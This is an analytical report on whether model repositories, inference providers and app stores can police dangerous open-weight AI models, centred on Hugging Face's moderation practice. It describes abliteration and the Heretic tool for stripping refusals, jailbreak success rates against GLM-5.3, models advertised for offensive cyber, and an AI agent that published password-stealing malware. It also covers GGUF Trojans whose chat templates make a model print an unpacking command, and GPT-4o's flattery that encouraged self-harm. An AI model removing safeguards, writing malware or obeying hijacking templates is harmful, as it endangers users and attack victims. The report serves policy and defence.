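# Model repositories, app stores and inference providers as enforcement points for cheap dangerous AI models

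## Why look to the companies that distribute AI models rather than those that build them?

Model repositories, inference providers and app stores distribute AI models to the people who use them. A model repository, such as Hugging Face, Civitai or the Chinese site ModelScope, is a website where users upload and download models. An inference provider runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. Apple's and Google's app stores carry phone apps that use AI models. Lawmakers have mostly aimed their rules for powerful AI at developers, the companies that train the models. Such rules work well while only a few companies can build a dangerous model and each keeps control of its own, but they work badly once thousands of people can build or copy one. The question then is whether distributors can do some of the enforcing.

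### From developer to user

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Many developers never release the file, and their own servers answer requests that customers send over the internet. This is called hosted access, and a model available only this way, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a closed model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

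People often modify the models they download. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which gives it new skills or changes its behavior. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. An adapter, which hobbyists usually call a LoRA after the technique, is an add-on file that changes what a model does, for example by making it draw a particular person. Adapters are tiny compared with the models they modify, so an amateur can make one on a home computer from a few dozen pictures.

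Hugging Face is the main place where people share AI models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the site's download logs and put the number of models there at more than two million. It also described a new layer between developers and users, made up of accounts that fine-tune, compress or repackage other people's models. One such account, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A regulator with authority over DeepSeek alone could not have regulated the account with more downloads.

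The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 17, 2026. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), it stopped accepting new subscribers within three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The company promised to release the full weights by July 27 so that other organizations could host and modify the model themselves. Few individuals could do so, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, while a top consumer graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes. A typical user therefore reaches K3 through Moonshot, an inference provider that has downloaded the weights, or an app whose maker pays one of them. A small model can run on the user's own laptop.

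### Why control at the source weakens

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, ban a customer, patch the model or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could take down its own copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, but it could not withdraw or change the copies other people hold.

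Safeguards built into a model's weights do not last long either. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can do is make removing them laborious. Uploaders have already published thousands of text models tuned not to refuse requests.

Developers could keep their weights private, and the most cautious do. That buys time, and the length of time depends on how quickly others can afford to build the same thing. A simple formula gives a sense of it:

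C(t) = C0 / g^t

Here C0 is what a capability costs to train today, g is the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year, and C(t) is the cost after t years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.8 million after two years ($100 million/6²) and under $80,000 after four ($100 million/6⁴). The rate is uncertain, so the table also gives the result for a gain half as large.

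| Years from now | Cost if g = 6 | Cost if g = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $16.7 million | $33.3 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million | $11.1 million |
| 3 | $463,000 | $3.7 million |
| 4 | $77,000 | $1.2 million |

The formula covers only computing. Salaries, data and failed experiments add to the cost, and for a small team they may well dominate it. The formula assumes that everyone knows the best methods, though laboratories keep many of theirs secret. It also assumes that the trend will hold for four years and apply equally to a tiny training run. Neither is guaranteed, and the trend may not apply to a tiny run because a model probably needs a certain size to store what it must know. Other omissions make the formula overestimate the cost. Chips get cheaper, and a latecomer can save much of the work by training on the outputs of a model that already has the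 skill. The formula also estimates only the cost of building a capability. Once somebody publishes weights that have it, everybody else can download them and pay only for the electricity or rented hardware to run them.

Falling costs also make training compute a less reliable way for regulators to decide which developers to watch. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The American AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025, set its threshold at 10^26. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will fall below the European threshold in about 15 months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of what the original GPT-4 took in 2023.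 It still scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch's estimates for several leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 are also below the European threshold, at between 4 and 6 × 10^24. Much larger successors such as Kimi K3 may have crossed it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a threshold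 of 10^26 operations would have missed some frontier models.

Meanwhile, the number of developers above the thresholds is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If Kaplan is right about outside estimates, these counts are probably somewhat high. Even so, the regulator's list is getting longer, while capable models that fall below the thresholds are left off it.

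By one estimate, a closed developer's caution currently gains about three months before an open-weight model matches what closed models can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open-weight score on December 3, 2026 and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. The gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the best score, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the distance from the true frontier could be larger.

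In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026, put the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on hacking tasks and simulated network attacks, and in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth for the models in that analysis.

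Whether the gap is three months or ten, it is short for a legal system. AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix the vulnerabilities those models find. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted the agencies as believing that nobody can keep strong hacking ability in benign hands any longer, and agreed with them.

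That goes a little too far, because developers of open-weight models still make choices that matter. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (programs that use a software flaw) and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights, according to Maier's summary of the company's announcement. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of science from the training data can leave a model knowing much less about dangerous biology, and that this survives later tampering better than trained refusals do, though one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. They are less hopeful about hacking, where harmful and useful knowledge are nearly the same. Developers' controls may therefore last longer for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, but in either case they depend on every capable developer choosing to apply them.

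### What each intermediary can see and do

The three kinds of company sit at different points on the route and have different powers over it.

| | What it can see | What it can do | What passes it by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model repository | The uploaded files, their descriptions, the uploader's account, download counts | Remove a model, suspend an account, gate downloads | Everything people do after downloading; mirrors, meaning copies on other sites |
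| Inference provider | Each request and each answer, the customer's account and payments | Decline to run a model, refuse or filter requests, monitor use, cut off a customer | Anyone who runs the model at home or moves to another provider |
| App store | The app, its description and advertising, the developer's identity, user complaints | Reject or remove an app, demand changes, close a developer's account | Websites, software that users install from elsewhere, changes an app's maker makes on its own server after approval |

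Gating means requiring users to meet a condition before they can download a model, such as accepting terms, giving their name or getting approval. It is the only tool that lets a repository learn who has downloaded a model.

In the table, the inference provider looks like the strongest enforcement point, and for very large models it is. Anyone without the hardware to hold 1.4 terabytes of weights has to rent it, and the firm that rents it out could monitor its use if it kept records. This advantage fades as small models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Users who dislike a provider's rules can then run a comparable model on their own computers.

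Repositories are useful enforcement points because so many people use the same one. Longpre and colleagues examined the 200 most downloaded models of each week over five years. These 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads from Hugging Face, and a small team could review that many by hand. About a million other models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up 2.4% of the total. Whether these rarely downloaded models matter depends on the harm, since an adapter that imitates a schoolteacher may do its damage with only ten downloads.

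Some services belong in two rows. A Space is a web page on Hugging Face that lets people use a model in their browser without installing anything. Hugging Face stores the page's code, as a repository does, and usually supplies the computer that runs it, as an inference provider does. The creator of a Space can also pass the work to an outside firm, in which case Hugging Face sees less of it.

### When does it make sense to enforce through a third party?

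Lawyers met this problem long before AI. An auditor who declines to sign false accounts, or a pharmacist who turns away a forged prescription, stops a wrong that someone else is trying to commit. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the classic account of such people in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper, in his sense, is a private party who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation from the wrongdoer. Kraakman argued that a legal duty on gatekeepers is likely to succeed under four conditions:

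- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can practically impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
- The gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever other markets are open to them.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

AI models plausibly meet Kraakman's condition that penalties alone cannot deter wrongdoers, because the people who misuse downloaded models are numerous and often anonymous, and many live outside the victim's jurisdiction. The condition about incentives is harder to judge. Repositories and app stores already remove some material under their own policies, and European, British and American law already gives them reasons to, so a new duty would have to add something to these. It is doubtful that a site with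 two million models could detect the dangerous ones at reasonable cost, since it has no quick way to learn what each can do. Reliable prevention is the hardest condition to meet, because Kraakman's version takes into account the wrongdoer's alternatives. A pharmacist's refusal works because the drug is scarce and other pharmacists will refuse too. Model weights are not scarce, so if one repository removes a model and another keeps a copy, a determined user can find the copy in a few minutes.

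A duty that falls short of Kraakman's standard can still be worth having, because having to spend a few minutes searching, or a few hours on technical work, deters some people. How many depends on who they are and what they want, which differ from one misuse to another.

### Three cases

The first case is an adapter that imitates a real person. Someone collects photographs of a singer or a former classmate, trains an adapter on them and uploads it to a repository. Anyone who combines it with an open-weight image model can then produce pictures of that person, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images made or shared without that person's consent. The adapter has one narrow purpose, which its name or sample pictures often reveal, so the repository can recognize it without running it. Many of the users are casual and want something easy, so removing the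 download link may well stop them.

The second case is a general image editor running in a Space. A visitor uploads a photograph and asks the model to edit it, perhaps by changing the background or by removing a person's clothes. Nothing in the weights marks the model as harmful, and removing it would take a useful tool from everyone else. The harm comes from particular requests, which only the company running the model can see. An app store has the same problem with a photo app whose description is accurate but leaves out its undressing function.

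The third case is an open-weight text model that helps with cyberattacks and that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Uploaders often label such models "abliterated" or "uncensored", which makes them easy to find and remove. But removing them may achieve little if the repository keeps an original that hardly refused in the first place. When AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, their safeguards barely got in the way; DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when asked again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple tricks got past the refusals of GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of attempts, though the researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to write working attacks from security fixes that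 the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

Most of the evidence on what platforms remove, and what happens afterwards, comes from sexual imagery and from models with their refusals removed. It applies only partly to cyberattacks. The harm from an imitation adapter grows with the number of casual users, so every obstacle that deters some of them prevents some harm. But a single competent criminal group can attack thousands of organizations with one copy of a strong hacking model, and it will make the effort to find one. Biological misuse probably resembles cyberattacks in that a few determined people account for most of the danger, although they would also need materials and laboratory skill that they can't download. Taking down a hacking model also removes a useful tool from the people defending those organizations.

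## How do model repositories decide what to remove?

Hugging Face mostly waits for someone to complain. It publishes a content policy, users or journalists point out models that break it, and staff decide what to do about each one. They could hardly check every upload by hand. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the site, which he said had more than 3 million models. Longpre and colleagues had put the number at a little over 2 million in 2025, so uploaders now add something like 2,500 a day. Huang promised that the site would go on supporting open-weight models from every developer, and nothing in that promise points to stricter rules.

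### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (Hugging Face, 2023), it named consent as a core value, meaning people's consent to what they see on the site and to how others represent them. It also wanted users and uploaders to settle disagreements in open discussion, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

The current version of Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change when it captured the policy again on October 21, 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent or used to harass people, any sexual content involving minors, terrorist content, hate speech, and other people's private information. The full wording is in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories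 Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

The hacking rules in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* bar content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Hugging Face reserves "immediate action" for clear violations.

This wording fits a virus better than a model. A virus does one thing, and an expert can usually tell from the code what that is. A language model that writes good software can also write malware on request. If Hugging Face applied the phrase about generating malicious code to every model that can do so, it would have to remove most of the strong coding models on the site. It evidently doesn't, so staff must be judging what the uploader made the model for.

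ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* reproduces a clause that lets Hugging Face act on material outside its list when machine learning creates new risks. A model tuned to help people make biological weapons would probably fall under that clause or under the ban on terrorist content. Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others use their models to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas indexes this duty as one for Australian users, so it probably comes from Australian law. Unlike most of the rules, it covers what other people might do with a model, whatever its maker intended.

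### From a complaint to a decision

To report a model on Hugging Face, a user opens a menu on the model's page, picks a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or something else) and writes a short description. The site then opens a public discussion there, according to the *Moderation* page of its documentation. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

Public reporting suits a dispute over missing documentation, but it works much less well for a woman who has found an adapter that makes nude pictures of her, since her complaint tells every visitor what the file does. She can write privately to Hugging Face's safety address, which its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, recommended to journalists in July 2025. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?*, when the journalists asked whether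 Hugging Face looks for violations itself or relies on others to find them, Tousignant said the team is always working to identify such content. She did not answer the follow-up questions.

The moderation team then reviews the complaint. Its possible responses, which ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes from the policy, run from a polite request to the closure of an account. They differ a great deal in what they do to someone who wants the model:

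| What Hugging Face does | What changes for someone who wants the model |
| --- | --- |
| Asks the uploader to cooperate or change it | Nothing, unless the uploader agrees |
| Takes it out of the rankings | It is harder to come across, but a direct link still works |
| Adds a "Not for All Audiences" label | A warning appears, which the visitor can click through |
| Gates it | The visitor must accept terms, give a name or wait for approval |
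| Disables or removes it | The download stops |
| Suspends or closes the account | The uploader's other models go too |

Gating isn't in the published list, but the list is open-ended and Hugging Face has used gating as a sanction. The warning label changes only how a visitor reaches the description, according to ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging*. Staff sometimes request the label publicly. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, for example, an employee with the username no-mad opened a discussion on an uploader's page to ask for it, and the page now has the label.

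Copyright complaints follow a stricter timetable. A rights holder sends a takedown notice, and the uploader can answer with a counter-notice. If the counter-notice meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the rights holder, who then has 14 US business days to sue. The procedure comes from US copyright law, under which a host normally restores the material if the rights holder doesn't sue.

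Uploaders who disagree with a decision can send their arguments and evidence to Hugging Face's legal department. The company promises to review the complaint and reply, but sets no deadline. Uploaders who are still dissatisfied can go to an out-of-court settlement body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Hugging Face has promised to take part in good faith, according to ConductAtlas.

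The public doesn't know how often the company takes any of these steps. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish figures on their moderation at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In its *2024 DSA Response*, Hugging Face asked the Commission to supplement the required spreadsheet with a version people could read easily, but it doesn't appear to have published a report. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many complaints it receives, what share it upholds or how long it takes to handle them, and they know about its decisions only from individual cases.

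### The cases that shaped the practice

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines incidents at Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The best known involved GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned the open-weight language model GPT-J on more than 100 million posts from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan. He used the model to run bots that posted some 30,000 messages on the forum without disclosing that they were bots. He also uploaded the model's weights to Hugging Face.

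Hugging Face at first left the model up because its description warned readers about what it produced, and only switched off the box that let visitors try it on the page. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, publicly explained this decision and criticized the experiment conducted on 4chan. The company then gated the download, and soon afterwards disabled it. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

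Gorwa and Veale argue from cases like this one that an AI model can "contain" content and is also an open-ended tool. Some models can reproduce text or pictures from their training data, so a file of weights may hold a copyrighted passage or an illegal image that nobody can find by opening the file. But most of what a model produces did not exist until a user asked for it. A host can judge a photograph by looking at it, but to judge a tool it has to guess what strangers will do with it. The same copy of GPT-4chan could serve a researcher training a hate-speech detector and a troll who wanted more hate speech. Kilcher could also point to a benefit, since his model beat GPT-J on a standard test of truthfulness.

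The more specialized a model is, the more easily a host can treat it as content. In 2019, the maker of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it, and users posted copies to GitHub. GitHub disabled the copies under its ban on sexually obscene material. The case was fairly easy because the program had a single, widely known purpose.

Repositories also have to decide how much to remove. GitHub (2021) said it takes the least restrictive action that deals with a violation, which usually means acting against a single project and leaving the rest of the account alone. This protects a developer with forty useful projects and one bad one, but it also means that someone has to report each adapter separately when an account posts little except sexual adapters.

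For years Civitai let users share adapters that imitated real people, as long as the pictures they posted on the site weren't sexual. The person depicted could ask for the adapter's removal. Moderators could enforce the rule on pictures posted to the site, but not on those people made at home with the same adapter. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on the adapters themselves, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

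Hugging Face has applied its rules unevenly. While China was blocking its site, the company removed several models that imitated President Xi Jinping singing. A co-founder who took one down said that its political purpose broke the terms of the software behind it, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Yet 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping But Not of Biden* found models on the site that did essentially the same for the American president, although the impersonation rule covers both men equally. The difference may be due to who complained, but fear of offending Beijing would also explain it.

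In July 2025 journalists at Transformer, an online publication about AI, sent Hugging Face links to dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, many with explicit file names. The company removed some of them and left others, and it did not ban the few accounts responsible for most of the uploads. One of the remaining models was for making videos of an actress, and its description referred to a film that came out when she was 15. Its file name did not mention pornography, but it was in a folder full of models that plainly were for making pornography. A moderator who checks one link at a time can miss this. With a brief further search, the journalists found many more models from the same accounts. A year later AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Hugging Face's Spaces, also criticized the company over sexual imagery.

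### Licenses, model cards and gating

Hugging Face encourages several ways for developers to limit what people do with their models. It promotes Responsible AI Licenses, which allow free use except for listed harmful purposes, and its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* gives the language model BLOOM as an example. Such a license gives the developer grounds to sue and a platform a reason to act. A co-founder used a license this way in the case of the Xi Jinping models.

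A license doesn't change how the weights behave, so enforcing it is up to the developer. The developer has to learn that someone broke the terms, identify them and decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble, and the person may be anonymous and in another country. Many developers don't restrict use at all. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT license, which puts no limits on use. Anyone may strip the model's safeguards and post the result, so any objection would have to come from the platform.

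Model cards, the descriptions that accompany models, are an even weaker control. A good card sets out a model's intended uses, its biases and the uses it is unfit for. The company writes detailed cards for its most downloaded models, but uploaders write the rest and can leave them blank or make them misleading. Cards are more useful to moderators as evidence. Nobody can tell what a model is for by reading its billions of weights, so staff often have only the name, the card and the sample outputs to go on. People who upload sexual adapters and hacking models tend to describe them frankly because they want others to find them.

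Gating is stronger than a license because the uploader can refuse access before the download begins, while a license works only afterwards. It fails once one approved user posts a copy without the gate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) notes that third parties who re-upload models on Hugging Face do not necessarily keep the original's login requirement, and without it people can download the copies anonymously. A gate does very little for a popular chatbot, but it can be useful for a dangerous specialist model, such as one trained on data about viruses, if it has only a few hundred vetted users who each have something to lose by leaking it.

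### Models that no longer refuse

Safeguard-stripped models are the hardest current category because it is unclear whether they break the rules. Most are made with a technique called abliteration. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on requests it refused and requests it answered, and found that a small part of the model largely determined whether it refused. Editing that part out of the weights leaves a model that rarely refuses and otherwise works much as before. A tool called Heretic now automates the process. It needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

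Several groups have counted models with their refusals removed, but their figures measure different things. NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium backed by the Department of Homeland Security and based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found about 600 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to NPR. This is the only count that shows growth over time, but it leaves out models whose makers removed the refusals by other means, such as fine-tuning.

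*Uncensored AI in the Wild* ran a broader search in 2025, scraping Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or cards contained any of 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unlock" and "roleplay". After removing duplicates and models that do not generate text, it counted 8,608 repositories. The larger number from an earlier year does not mean that stripped models have since become rarer. Searching for "roleplay" also finds models made for interactive fiction, and the paper kept doubtful cases. Many entries are also the same model in a different file format, since more than half of the repositories used a format meant for home computers.

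Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that a narrower search in July 2026 found more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". At about the same time, the security firm ThreatDown counted more than 6,000, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads overstate the number of users, because a program that starts on a fresh rented computer may download the whole model again. All these model counts rely on what uploaders wrote, so they miss any stripped model whose uploader didn't disclose the change. Even the highest count is under 0.3% of the models on the site.

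The labels are fairly accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe requests, on topics such as election disinformation and instructions for crimes. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion.

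Removing a model's safeguards stops it from refusing requests but adds no knowledge, so a small model without safeguards may comply with a harmful request and still give useless advice. This is less reassuring for hacking than for biology, because an ordinary coding model already has most of the relevant skill. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 wrote a working exploit for known browser vulnerabilities in about one attempt in eight. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

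Experts disagree about whether such models belong on a public site. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that Hugging Face is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the finished product to everyone is different. Terrorism researchers have similar worries. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) treats abliterated models as a counterterrorism problem. NPR describes a message in a pro-ISIS chat room whose author claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives.

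Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, replies that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". He regards refusals as censorship by a handful of companies, and fears a world in which only the powerful have unrestricted models. A more practical defense is that security researchers need a model that will discuss attacks, and police can use one to simulate a terrorist plot. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, says he feels torn.

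Woodward's argument is stronger for hacking than Weidmann allows, because a model that writes exploits on request does more than answer questions. But the argument supports banning stripped versions of the few most capable models much better than it supports banning all 6,500. A site could review those few by hand. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so staff would not have many accounts to watch.

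### The offensive cyber model

Hugging Face has not set a rule for removals that outsiders can identify. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, Stokel-Walker found the same uploader still offering another abliterated GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, the strongest open-weight model family.

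Other accounts went further, including one that offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) and ransomware. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one model explicitly for cyberattacks but not the others. The company did not respond and has given no public explanation.

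The policy's wording partly explains this. If "designed to" depends on the uploader's stated purpose, a model that its maker advertises for attacks breaks the rule, but one that merely doesn't refuse may not. That would explain why the uploader's other models stayed up, but not why the GLM-5.3 derivative with the ransomware tests did, since on any ordinary reading it is an attempt to generate malicious code. Perhaps nobody had reported it. Staff may also consider offensive security legitimate work, since companies pay specialists to break into their networks and find the weak points, though that reasoning would also have covered the model they removed.

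Hugging Face acts when a file is itself an attack. By November 29, 2026, it had disabled five repositories whose files carried a Trojan or hidden instructions meant to hijack AI agents, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Several had "uncensored" in their names. Staff could judge these files without guessing how people would use them.

If repositories judge everything else by its stated purpose, an uploader can pass the test by choosing a more neutral name. The test would still do some good, because a novice who searches for "offensive cyber" would find less, and fewer people would see models advertised for ransomware. It would not hinder a criminal group that already knows which model it wants.

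## Can a platform tell which models are dangerous?

Moderators who judge a model by its name and description are relying on what the uploader chose to write. A platform that wanted firmer evidence would have to examine the model itself. It could look for four things:

- malicious code, meaning hidden instructions that attack the computer of whoever downloads the model
- a known banned file, meaning an exact copy of something the platform has already removed
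- a descendant of a known model, meaning a version that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model
- a dangerous capability, meaning a skill such as breaking into networks or planning work with a dangerous virus

Software can find exact copies of a model at almost no cost, and Hugging Face already scans millions of files for malicious code. Tests for whether one model descends from another have improved quickly since 2025, but researchers have mostly tried them on small benchmarks. Dangerous capability matters most for cyber and biological misuse, and it is by far the hardest of these four things to detect.

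### Malicious code

A file of model weights should hold only numbers, and Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors for that purpose. Many uploads still use pickle, an older Python format that can also hold instructions, which run as soon as someone loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains how to build a pickle file that prints a taunt and then returns the expected data. An attacker could use the same method to install spyware.

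Hugging Face scans a repository each time it changes, according to its *Malware Scanning*. The antivirus program ClamAV compares the files with known malware. A second scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the outside functions they would call. Rebuilding a table of numbers takes only a few harmless functions, so a call to one that executes any text as code stands out. The company warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof". When a scan finds something, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to delete the file, so removal still depends on the owner or on staff.

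Security companies add their own checks to Hugging Face. Cisco supplies a version of ClamAV adapted to model files, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results now appear beside files on the site. The scanners sometimes disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* reports that Hugging Face can label a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's scanner finds nothing malicious, and that the reverse also happens. This is probably partly because code inside a model isn't always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, so each company has to decide how much of it to tolerate.

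Other repositories do much less. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, compared five platforms, using their documentation and public code as of October 2025:

| Platform | Model repositories | Check on new uploads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | Automatic scans of every upload |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | No documented scan |
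| ModelScope | 68,736 | No documented scan |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | No documented scan |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | Maintainers review each contribution by hand |

Some platforms may scan without disclosing it, and some may have started scanning since. But the only site that reviewed everything by hand had 16 repositories.

Even Hugging Face's scanners can miss dangerous code that comes with a model. Some models include their own Python programs, which run on the user's computer if the user agrees to trust them. Siddiq and colleagues found 36,697 repositories with such programs on Hugging Face. They ran ClamAV and several of the site's other scanners on the programs, and the scanners found nothing in the code that runs when a user loads the model, because they mainly inspect the weight files. Tools built for checking source code raised thousands of alarms, but most concerned careless programming. One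 malware tool flagged 2,562 of the repositories, but 83% of its matches were for the marker of a harmless 3D-graphics format.

Attackers have used this blind spot. On November 24, 2026, an AI agent published a fake model on Hugging Face that stole passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a repository that had no weights, and the site showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog, which had discovered them, found no real victims.

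Three days later, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, apparently the same five that Hugging Face had disabled by November 29. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a Trojan at the end of files in GGUF, a format popular for running models at home. They later changed the template that wraps every prompt so that the model would print the command that unpacks the Trojan.

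These scans protect the person who downloads a model, but not the people that person might attack. A model that writes ransomware on request passes all of them if its uploader saves it in a clean format. Hugging Face could still use its scanning system for enforcement by adding another check when it examines each upload. ModelScope and OpenCSG might first have to build a system for examining uploads.

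### Exact copies of banned files

A platform can use hashes to recognize files it has already removed. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Identical files always give the same string, and different files practically never do. The platform computes the string once, when a file is uploaded, and checks it against a list of banned strings. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, which depends only on the contents.

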